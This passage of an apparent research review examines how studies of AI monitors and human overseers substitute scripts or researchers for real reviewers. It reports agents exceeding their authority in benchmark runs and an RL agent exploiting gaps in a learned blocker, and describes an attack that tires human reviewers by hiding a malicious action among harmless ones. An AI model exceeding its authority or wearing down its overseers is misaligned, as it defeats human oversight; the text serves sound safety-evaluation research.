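Hawkins and Mittelstadt, in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), searched papers from two machine learning conferences for mentions of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Their keywords included "mturk", "crowd", "rater", "annotator" and "participant". McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model instead of keywords to search the full text of 9,556 papers from the AAAI and NeurIPS conferences between 2021 and 2023. The model processed each paper in 1,000-character sections, flagged any sign of human participants, and then used the flagged signs to classify the paper.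 It identified 838 papers, or 8.8%, that had collected new data from people, a somewhat higher rate than the keyword search had suggested.

McKee gives several likely reasons for the difference. The keyword list lacked terms such as "volunteer" and "user study", and errors in extracting text from PDF files can prevent exact matches. Many papers mentioned their participants only in the methods or results, sometimes in a single sentence. Even 8.8% may be too low, because McKee's spot checks removed papers the model had wrongly included but could not recover papers it had missed.

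Stand-ins are probably harder to find than participants. Researchers have little reason to mention in an abstract that a script played the user, and they have no common name for it. One paper may describe an "oracle", another "ground-truth labels" and another a "user simulator", while some will only state that the program denies every flagged request. A search for "oracle" would also return some irrelevant matches, because Oracle is the name of a database company.

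A direct search for stand-ins would miss some and make them look rarer than they are. If a researcher instead counted the papers with human studies and assumed that all the others used stand-ins, every missed human study would make stand-ins look more common. This second method also has a more basic flaw, since many papers without human participants test a mechanism that has no human part to replace.

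Keyword searches can still help if researchers check what the search leaves out. Suh and colleagues could read a random 300 of the 18,001 papers that did not match their terms. If 15 of those contained a human study, they would estimate about 900 in the whole group, and the overall share would rise from 0.7% to 5.6%. If none did, the true rate among the unmatched papers would probably be no higher than about 1%, but that could still mean up to 180 papers, more than the 128 they found.

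### What a proper count would need

To count how often this happens, researchers would first need a sampling frame, which is a list of every paper from a chosen period that tests a monitor, shield or overseer for an AI system. They would then draw their sample from that list. The list would need to cover more than conference proceedings, because Anthropic published its study of paid testers on its own website and much work on AI agents appears first as preprints.

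The sample must also be large enough. A result of 27% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 papers and about four with 400. If only one paper in 20 dealt with shields, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 such papers, too few for a useful percentage. Drawing a separate sample for each type of mechanism would therefore be better.

Researchers also have to choose a unit of counting. Kodathala and colleagues used an oracle, approvers with set error rates and language models in a single paper. Counting papers would add one to the total and hide the fact that they used three kinds of stand-in. Counting trials would be worse, because their thousands of scripted trials would dominate the total. A sensible unit is one component in one experiment, such as "the approver in the scripted test". Researchers could also report the share of papers with at least one stand-in.

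This choice also helps define the denominator for the share of simulated overseers, which should include only experiments where a human decision is part of the proposed mechanism. A monitor that blocks commands automatically has no overseer, so including it would lower the percentage without making any experiment more realistic.

#### Coding rules and hard cases

Coders need written rules for recognising each of the four kinds of stand-in. They should compare each component with the one the paper proposes for real use. For example, a language model that approves actions should not be coded as a stand-in if the paper proposes using that same model to approve them.

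Some studies combine real and simulated parts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), employees of a technology company checked an AI agent's finished work using a new interface, which the team ran as a Wizard of Oz study. A complete version would need software to track which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. A coder should record the overseers as real and the interface as having a hand-simulated component, because a single label for the whole study would be wrong about one of them.

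*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is harder to classify because real overseers watched a recorded agent, which fits none of the four kinds of stand-in. The paper studies dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users. Its 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator on video. They could pause the video to simulate Operator's requests for confirmation. A real request interrupts the user, but these participants had to decide for themselves when to pause. The coding scheme therefore needs an "other" category and a note on what the replacement changed.

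Sometimes researchers leave a component out entirely, without using a stand-in. A paper might report that a monitor caught 90% of harmful actions and conclude that it would prevent 90% of the harm. This assumes that someone responds to every alarm correctly and in time, although the experiment includes no such response. Coders should mark the missing component as "assumed perfect" so that it is still counted.

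#### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the same papers independently before comparing their answers. Wang and colleagues did this for a random 20% of their sample. One researcher then coded the rest, and the other made spot checks. Suh and colleagues had three people score each paper and settle disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often the scorers had disagreed.

The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. A common alternative is Cohen's kappa:

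κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10% of components as hand-simulated. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa that low would be a reason to rewrite the rules and code the papers again.

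#### Disclosure as a separate question

Coders should record separately whether an experiment used a stand-in and whether the paper disclosed it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used a stand-in and disclosed it. Its limitations section adds that an automatic version might make mistakes and produce different annotations, so it would need its own evaluation. A count that combined the two facts would put this paper in the same category as one that left readers to assume the software worked.

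Coders should also note where the disclosure appears, because fewer readers see a sentence in an appendix than one in the abstract. They should also be careful when comparing venues. Among the papers with human participants in McKee's count, 53.6% of those at NeurIPS reported an independent ethical review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. Some of that gap may come from what each conference asks authors to report, and differences in how often papers report stand-ins could have the same cause.

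If a paper does not mention a stand-in, a coder who reads only the text will record the component as real. For a subsample of papers with released code, a second coder could inspect the code to see what made each decision. This would give a rough estimate of how many stand-ins the main count missed, although researchers who release their code may also be more open about their methods.

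## What a result with a stand-in can and cannot establish

Suppose a company runs a programming agent with a two-part safeguard. A monitor reads every command the agent issues and flags the ones that look harmful. Unflagged commands run at once, while flagged commands wait until a human reviewer approves or blocks them. To test the safeguard, researchers replace the reviewer with a script that holds the correct label for each command. The script blocks every flagged command that is harmful and approves the others, and almost no harmful commands run.

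That result is good evidence for some claims about the safeguard and no evidence for others, depending on what the perfect reviewer left unchanged in the experiment and what it removed.

### Four kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for experiments on how access to AI affects people. It builds on a framework by Shadish, Cook and Campbell that groups the ways an experiment can mislead by the type of validity they undermine. These types include construct, internal and external validity, and many researchers add ecological validity.

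Construct validity is whether an experiment measures what it claims to measure. An experiment that replaces the human reviewer with a simulated perfect one can still test the claim that the monitor flags 99% of harmful commands. The simulated reviewer blocks every harmful command the monitor flags, so any that run are ones the monitor missed. The experiment cannot test whether human oversight stops 99% of harmful commands, because no human reviewed them.

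Oversight is hard to measure even when people do the overseeing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work could contain silent defects, which cause no obvious failure. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to expose these defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Scoring their activity or confidence would therefore have measured the wrong thing, and Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled studies of oversight rely on proxy measures. When a script that already contains the answers replaces the human overseer, the experiment no longer includes the problem of finding evidence.

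Assuming a perfect reviewer also means assuming that each command has a correct label. In Turan's study, the three language-model personas agreed only moderately on the 125 agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.52. Their majority verdict matched the study's reference label for 74% of the actions. One person assigned those reference labels, so on borderline actions a "perfect" reviewer is one who agrees with that person.

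Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a similar gap in tests that ask a language model what it would do in a given situation. They argue that the answer is a poor measure of how an agent built on the same model would behave. The agent works from long, messy input in which nobody points out the important fact, and it acts through tools instead of picking from a few options. They call their evidence preliminary. The same doubt applies to a test that gives human or AI reviewers a one-line description of a command and asks whether they would block it.

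Internal validity concerns whether what the experimenter varied caused the observed difference. A perfect scripted reviewer helps here because it applies the same labels throughout the session, does not learn, and does not favor either monitor. If two monitors produce different results with the same script, the monitors caused the difference. But the script also removes every effect that a monitor has through the reviewer. Clear explanations may help a person decide well, and constant false alarms may wear that person down. The script responds to neither, so the experiment captures only the monitor's direct effect.

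External validity is whether a result holds for other people, systems and settings. The monitor's catch rate can carry over to a system with real reviewers if the test commands resemble the ones the agent will issue and the agent behaves the same way whoever reviews it. But an agent may try another approach after a reviewer blocks a command, so a reviewer who blocks different commands can change which commands the monitor checks next.

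Simulating a perfect reviewer removes the variation between real reviewers, which can be large. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people sorted genuine alarms about network attacks from false ones, and their individual catch rates ranged from 29% to 100%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about the configuration it tested. By that standard, the company's result is evidence about its safeguard when paired with a hypothetical perfect reviewer.

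Ecological validity concerns whether an experiment's conditions resemble those of real use. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats it as a subtype of external validity and notes that it is a judgement rather than a computable statistic. The company's test may be realistic in most respects, with real commands, real files and the real monitor, but it leaves out the interruptions, deadlines and long uneventful stretches of the reviewer's working day.

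Experts can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session. Both conditions used real experts and the same images, so recruiting qualified reviewers does not by itself make a test realistic.

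### How many harmful commands get through

A formula shows how the monitor and the reviewer combine. Let N be the number of commands, b the share that are harmful, m the monitor's catch rate, and h the share of flagged harmful commands that the reviewer blocks.

The agent issues N × b harmful commands. The monitor flags N × b × m of them, and the reviewer blocks N × b × m × h. The rest get through:

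expected misses = N × b − N × b × m × h = N × b × (1 − m × h)

The two catch rates multiply because the safeguard stops a harmful command only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer then blocks it. The formula holds even if the monitor and the reviewer tend to overlook the same commands, as long as h is the reviewer's catch rate on only the harmful commands that the monitor flagged. If researchers instead measure h on harmful commands in general, it could be too high or too low.

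With a perfect reviewer, h is 1 and the expected number of misses is N × b × (1 − m), which does not include the monitor's false-alarm rate. The script sorts 10,000 flagged commands as accurately as ten, so a test that counts only misses never penalises excessive flagging.

Suppose two monitors check the same 10,000 commands, ten of which (0.1%) are harmful. Monitor A catches more of the harmful commands than Monitor B but raises ten times as many false alarms. The reviewer's catch rates in the fifth row are assumptions, chosen to represent someone who checks less carefully when there are more false alarms.

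| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's catch rate (m) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Expected misses with a perfect reviewer | 0.1 | 1 |
| Assumed catch rate of a real reviewer (h) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected misses with that reviewer | 5.05 | 2.8 |

With the perfect reviewer, A lets through a tenth as many harmful commands as B, but with the assumed human reviewer it lets through nearly twice as many as B.

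A smaller drop in h would also reverse the order. A remains the better monitor only if its product m × h is larger than B's, so the catch rate of A's reviewer must be at least 0.90 / 0.99, or about 91%, of that of B's reviewer. If B's reviewer catches 80% of flagged harmful commands, A's has to catch about 73%, so a fall of eight percentage points is enough to make B better. Turan's assumed fatigue formula, with one reviewer handling the whole queue and a capacity of 25, gives about 7.7 misses for A and 5.3 for B.

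The monitors' rates in this example are plausible. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of agents' behaviour and measured a catch rate of 95.4% with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. If 0.1% of cases were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated that, at a 0.1% attack rate, only about 1 in 250 of one detector's alarms would be genuine. That detector had scored a respectable 0.879 on the usual summary measure, which is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case. Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system.

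### Whether false alarms lower the reviewer's catch rate

The reversal depends on h being lower for the monitor with more false alarms. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect this, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

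The intrusion-detection experiment was closer to the reviewer's job, and its result was weaker. Its participants, recruited at a university, played junior security analysts and decided which alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. A typical alarm reported that someone had logged in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. One group saw 25 genuine and 25 false alarms, and its catch rate had a median of 83% and a mean of 78%. The other group saw seven genuine and 43 false alarms, and its catch rate had a median of 86% and a mean of 69%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

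The false alarms had other harmful effects. The median participant in the group that saw more of them took 40% longer. In that group, a median of 33% of the alarms each participant passed on were genuine, compared with 80% in the other group. One participant explained that passing on extra alarms seemed safer than missing a threat.

This is evidence against assuming that h must fall sharply, but it does not cover the two monitors in the example. False alarms made up 50% and 86% of all alarms in the experiment, but would make up about 92% of B's alarms and 99% of A's. Participants also handled about 50 alarms rather than 1,000, and did so in under an hour. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* contrasts its result with an earlier phishing experiment in which detection fell only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

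Studies of collision warnings in driving simulators have also had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which drivers complied less with a system that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same.

The remedy for a decline would also depend on its cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Clinicians may be overloaded by the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Ten reviewers sharing Monitor A's alarms would have about 100 each, which should reduce both problems. But 99% of each reviewer's alarms would still be false, so the prevalence effect would remain.

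Existing research therefore doesn't provide the values 0.5 and 0.8. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Researchers who account for fatigue often assume the shape of its effect. For example, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a system to share decisions with a simulated expert whose error rate follows a preset curve.

### The feasibility argument

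The most modest use of a stand-in is to show that a design can work at all:

1. The safeguard met its goal with the stand-in.
2. A component that performs about as well as the stand-in could exist in practice.
3. Therefore the safeguard can meet its goal in practice.

A test with a scripted reviewer can rule out failures in the software around the reviewer. The monitor may be too slow, the agent may find a way to run commands without going through it, or the "block" button may not stop a command that has already started. Irshad and colleagues showed something similar for browsers. Their software read the true recipient and amount from the page and held the payment until it received an answer.

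The obvious objection is that a perfect reviewer could not exist, which makes the second premise false. The test then shows only that the safeguard would work with a component nobody can have. Steinfeld and colleagues raise the same problem for real technology, citing software that in theory tracks human poses precisely enough for interaction with a robot but is too slow and demanding to be practical soon.

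Researchers can answer this by working out how good the component has to be. Suppose the company can tolerate two misses among the ten harmful commands. Then m × h must be at least 0.8, so a reviewer working with Monitor A has to catch about 81% of flagged harmful commands, and one working with Monitor B about 89%. The company can test real reviewers against this requirement, which replaces an impossible one. The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below either figure, although they were not working with these monitors.

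The argument then supports the conditional conclusion that the design works if reviewers reach a stated catch rate under the workload the monitor creates. That is often what a developer needs to know before paying for a study with people. It does not establish how likely reviewers are to reach that rate, which is why Steinfeld and colleagues accept simplified humans in published work only under limited conditions.

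### The upper-bound argument

A failure with a perfect component can be more informative than a success. If Monitor C catches only 60% of harmful commands, it lets four in ten run without review, and no reviewer who sees only flagged commands can stop them. The general argument compares the system's performance with the stand-in, S(stand-in), to its performance with the real component, S(real):

1. The stand-in is at least as good as the real component in every respect that affects the outcome.
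2. The system's performance never falls when the component improves in any of those respects.
3. Therefore S(real) is no higher than S(stand-in).
4. S(stand-in) falls short of the goal.
5. Therefore S(real) falls short as well.

The formula for expected misses satisfies the second premise, because a higher h always means fewer misses if nothing else changes. But it describes the reviewer by a single number, and real components differ in more than one way.

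A script that knows the labels applies them better than any person, but it may lack abilities that a person has. A reviewer can open the file that a command would delete, ask a colleague, or notice a kind of harm that the researchers never labelled. Kodathala and colleagues treated the results of their scripted approver as an upper bound, which is reasonable for a person who sees only the card. Someone who also telephoned the payee might stop an attack that the card didn't show. The first premise therefore requires a stand-in that has better judgement than the real component and at least as much information and as many options.

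The second premise can fail even in purely automatic systems. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a type of system that self-driving cars use. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. With one of the detectors, the score for detecting cars (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75. They think this happened because the new model was less accurate at long range, where most cars are.

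Perfect distance data raised the score to 68.06, so the upper bound held in that experiment even though a partial improvement had made the system worse. Wu and colleagues also constructed an example in which the bound fails. Two models feed a third, which has learned to rely on the way their errors offset each other. Replacing one of the two with an error-free model removes information the third needs, and the third performs worse even after retraining.

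A safeguard with a reviewer could behave this way if the agent adapts. Suppose a stricter reviewer leads the agent to use more commands that the monitor does not recognise. If h rises from 0.8 to 1 while m falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the safeguard stops 70% of harmful commands instead of 72%. A test with a perfect reviewer would then understate how well the safeguard could work with a real one, and a researcher might reject a design that narrowly meets its goal.

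Defenders of the argument can reply that such cases are unusual and that researchers can look for them by repeating the test with scripted reviewers that make mistakes at several rates. If misses rise steadily as the reviewer gets worse, there is no evidence that a worse reviewer would miss less. This check cannot reveal abilities that every scripted reviewer lacks, so researchers also have to compare what the script could see and do with what a real reviewer could.

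The argument is very strong for Monitor C. The real reviewer never sees an unflagged command, so extra skill cannot help with it, and the only remaining doubt is whether the agent would behave differently. The argument is much weaker when the design fails because the script could not ask a question or look something up.

A good result with a perfect reviewer also establishes only the best the safeguard can do, and it may perform far worse with a real reviewer. In the example, 0.1 is a correct lower bound on Monitor A's expected misses, but the number in use could still be 5.05.

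### The isolation argument

Researchers who compare two designs often say that the stand-in does not matter because both designs were tested with the same one. Irshad and colleagues make this argument for their approval card. They also tested an ordinary confirmation box that describes an action in the web page's own words, so that a disguised transfer appears as "Save draft". Attacks succeeded in 72% of trials with the ordinary box, almost as often as with no approval step, and in none with the card. They attribute the whole gap between the box and the card to what the user was shown, reasoning that the simulated user was identical.

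The reasoning has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Both designs had the same stand-in.
2. Nothing else differed between the two conditions.
3. Therefore the design caused the difference in the experiment.
4. The design has the same effect with a real component as with the stand-in.
5. Therefore the design would make the same difference in real use.

The first two premises need qualifying in this experiment. With the ordinary box, the coded user refused only if the visible description contained an alarming verb that was missing from the task, but with the card, it refused every action that the browser had marked as high-risk. On the page whose $20 button sends 2,000 to an attacker, a user who applied the verb rule to the card would approve the payment because the task had asked for one. Some of the difference between the box and the card therefore comes from the change of rule.

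The condition with the card also included a check that compares the recipient and amount at the moment of sending with those the user approved. This check, not the user, stopped an attack in which the page switched the recipient after approval. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep conditions identical except for the feature under test, and not to bundle that feature with other improvements.

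A more careful experiment could fix both problems, but it would still need the premise that the effect is the same with a real component. Statisticians call this the absence of an interaction between the design and the component. If Y(d, c) is the outcome of design d with component c, it requires

Y(new, real) − Y(old, real) = Y(new, stand-in) − Y(old, stand-in)

The two monitors show how easily this fails. With a perfect reviewer, B has 0.9 more expected misses than A. If the reviewer's catch rate is h for both monitors, the difference is N × b × h × (0.99 − 0.90), or 0.9 × h, so it shrinks to 0.45 when h is 0.5. If the catch rate is 50% with A and 80% with B, B instead has 2.25 fewer expected misses than A.

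Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted user would weaken every condition in their test of the approval card, but the conditions would not weaken equally. Someone who approves everything without reading gets no benefit from accurate information, so apart from the attacks that the automatic check stops, they would let through about as many with the card as with the ordinary box.

People who are shown better evidence do not always make better decisions. In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants who used the new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A test using a scripted reviewer that always extracts every relevant fact would not have shown this.

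The best reply is to draw conclusions only about the experiment. A test that uses the same stand-in with two screens can show that one screen contains enough information to stop an attack and the other does not. Irshad and colleagues limit their claim in roughly this way, and a scripted user is well suited to establishing it.

To go further, researchers have to test for an interaction by running both designs with at least two components of different quality. This is easy with scripts but hard with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing for an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing for a simple difference between two conditions, so a small study with people that finds no interaction may have been unable to detect one.

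### The ranking argument

Developers who have to choose between two designs may not need to know how large the difference is. For them it is enough that the better design stays better:

1. Design A did better than design B with the stand-in.
2. Replacing the stand-in with a real component may change both scores, but not their order.
3. Therefore design A is better in real use.

This requires less of the experiment than the isolation argument does, because the difference can shrink as long as its sign doesn't change. In the example, A still has fewer misses than B for any reviewer whose catch rate is the same with both monitors. A reviewer who catches only half of the flagged harmful commands would leave 5.05 misses with A and 5.5 with B.

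The objection is that designs affect the people who work with them, so there is often no reason to expect the same catch rate under different designs. For example, in Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, sending every action for review was less safe than sending only some.

An attacker could cause this reversal deliberately. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. A strict guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. A more selective guard sent 26%, and the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A perfect reviewer would have blocked the malicious action every time it came up for review, so the extra requests could not have made the strict guard perform worse. These figures come from the same assumed fatigue formula, so they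 show how a reversal could happen, not how often it does.

Rankings can also omit how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A ranking by unaided accuracy would show them as nearly equal, although one needed about a third more human review.

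Some rankings are much more reliable than others, and researchers can often tell which. If one monitor has both a higher catch rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, a reviewer who gets worse with more false alarms can only widen its lead. The language-model judge in *StepShield* had both advantages over a monitor based on fixed patterns, which caught 86% of harmful actions and raised false alarms on 78% of harmless ones. Their order could change only for some other reason, such as the judge flagging harmful actions that people found harder to recognise.

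When one monitor catches more and the other raises fewer false alarms, as with A and B, researchers can report the point at which the order reverses. B overtakes A if A's extra false alarms make the reviewer lose a little over 9% of their catch rate. If B caught only 30% of harmful commands instead of 90%, the reviewer would have to lose about 70%. A developer could reasonably choose A over that weaker monitor based on a scripted test alone, but choosing between the original two requires measuring h for each monitor, with real reviewers and a realistic number of false alarms.

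## Human overseers replaced by researchers or scripts

Measuring how many harmful actions human overseers catch requires recruiting people and having them do realistic work for many hours. Some researchers avoid this by acting as the overseer themselves, and others write a script that makes the overseer's decisions. A researcher can still overlook something, as any overseer can, but a script makes only the mistakes its author planned.

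### Two researchers overseeing a game-playing agent

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked how an AI agent could learn by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. A reinforcement learning agent can't do this on its own, because it learns that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something similar. So they put a person between the agent and its environment.

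At each step, the overseer sees the current situation and the action the agent proposes. The overseer allows acceptable actions. If an action is catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software records each situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers then use these records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. After that, the overseer can stop watching, but the Blocker stays in place permanently.

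Atari video games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose one for each of three games:

- in Pong, the agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers;
- in Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level.

The experiments were designed around catastrophes that an overseer could still avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer only had to recognise immediate danger and did not need to be good at the game.

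Two of the paper's four authors, Saunders and Sastry, acted as the overseers. They slowed the games so a person could keep up, and watched for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over, and the games ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers tuned the Blocker to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked harmless actions.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

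For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were free to cause it. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. An agent that has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone no longer sees it, and further training gradually erases the lesson, so the Blocker has to stay in place. A trained agent tried to enter the zone about 12 times per thousand games. This fell to three when the researchers switched off its learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices.

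Road Runner was harder because the agent can repeat part of the first level by dying at the right moment, and it scores more there than on the second level. It therefore gains from any way of dying that the Blocker does not recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare until the agent had played about 16 million frames. It then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it.

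The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a twentyfold drop. An agent without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, 50 times the final rate. Even at the final rate, ten million frames of play would include about 1,000 deaths.

### What the researchers could do that others could not

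The proposal calls for a human overseer, so Saunders and Sastry were standing in for another kind of person rather than a machine. That person would be hired to watch the agent and would not have designed the experiment. Saunders and Sastry had helped decide what counted as a catastrophe, knew what the labels were for, and had a strong interest in getting them right.

These advantages matter less for the central claim, that a classifier can learn an overseer's decisions well enough to take over. Attentive overseers are a reasonable choice for testing that claim. The results in Pong and Space Invaders show that a classifier can learn a simple kind of catastrophe from good labels, but they don't show that hired overseers would produce labels of that quality.

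The Road Runner results suggest that label quality matters a great deal. Two people who had designed the study labelled a slowed-down game with an easily recognised danger, yet correcting their mistakes removed 95% of the remaining deaths. Overseers who knew less about the experiment or worked longer shifts could easily have made more mistakes.

The correction was also possible only because the setting was a game, where the researchers could review old episodes for frames on which the Blocker disagreed with the label. Outside a game, an overseer who fails to block a catastrophe can correct the label afterwards, which helps the classifier but does not undo the harm.

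The choice of catastrophes also limits the result. Saunders and colleagues expect their method to work better for dangers that an overseer can avert at the last moment, and note that driving involves both these dangers and ones that can't be averted so late. Programming agents also pose both kinds. An overseer can block a folder-deleting command just before it runs, but a subtle fault in a program may cause no trouble until weeks after someone approved it.

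### The cost of an overseer's time

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human labour their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time the overseer spends watching, t is the average time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs for its training. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

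0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio ρ was this low because an untrained agent constantly tries to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that already behaved this well, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

without a break, which is about 330 eight-hour days. Faster overseers would not solve the problem. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, collecting the examples would take two weeks of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which the agent can fall off a ledge, they estimate at least a year.

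Collecting examples of an agent's mistakes therefore takes more work the safer the agent already is. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out danger early in training, or an algorithm that calls the overseer only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. Such an algorithm would itself be a safety mechanism, because a catastrophe could occur whenever it failed to call the overseer.

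The formula assumes that the overseer stays equally accurate however long the wait between catastrophic actions. In the Pong experiment, one occurred about every two minutes. With a ratio of 100,000, the overseer would see one about every 22 hours. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the labels would probably become less accurate as well as more expensive.

### Approvers written as scripts

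Today's AI agents work with web pages, files and accounts, and their overseers often have to approve or deny one action at a time. That decision is much easier to script than four hours of watching a game. Irshad and colleagues scripted it in their browser test and limit their main claim to what the approval card shows. They propose a study of real users that would measure how many attacks people catch and how quickly they tire of the card and of an ordinary confirmation box.

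Attacks failed with every language model they tested, so elsewhere in the paper they compare the card to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car whether the driver is an expert or a beginner. But emergency braking needs no decision from the driver, whereas the card stops most attacks only if the user denies the action. The comparison better fits their automatic check, which cancels a payment if the page changes the recipient after approval.

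The paper's figures indicate how much the result depended on the script. With the card, the agent reached the harmful action in 76% of attack trials. If a user had denied only half of these actions, up to 38% of attacks would have succeeded instead of none. That would still be far below the 72% with the ordinary confirmation box, and a half-attentive user would have done worse with the box too.

The system also blocked no legitimate tasks, but this result depends on the script too, because the script approved every card not marked as high-risk. A nervous user might refuse a legitimate payment. The system showed an average of 0.94 requests per legitimate task, almost as many as the ordinary box. Irshad and colleagues hope to limit fatigue by letting users approve routine actions with a single tap. A script doesn't get tired or form habits, so the test could not show whether single-tap approval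 would keep users attentive or lead them to tap without reading.

The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' authorisation benchmark has a more complicated script. It judges each part of the agent's messages separately and restates the user's intention if the agent asks what the user wants. It never checks on the agent and replies only when the agent writes first.

Zhang and colleagues note that real users, unlike their stand-ins, may give incomplete or contradictory instructions, change their minds, or negotiate over what the agent may do. They may also be slow to reply or tired of confirming things, which could affect whether agents ask at all.

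For these reasons, they treat the link between consulting the user and staying within authority only as an association, even though the odds of exceeding authority were 40% lower when agents consulted the user, after they adjusted for the model, the software running it, the amount of reasoning and the type of task. A more realistic user would remove only part of the doubt, because agents decide when to ask and may ask mainly in tasks where the limits of their authority are easy to notice.

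The benchmark's main result depends much less on the simulated user. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In about two-thirds of all runs, the agent did not consult the user before finishing, so the user's replies could not have influenced what it did up to that point. But real users can interrupt an agent without being asked, which the simulated user never does.

### When people step in

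A robot can learn from a person who takes over the controls when something goes wrong. Experiments with people are slow, so robotics researchers usually develop these learning methods with simulated overseers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated overseers with human ones.

Eight participants who were familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three object-handling tasks. They could take over at any time with a hand controller, and were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs.

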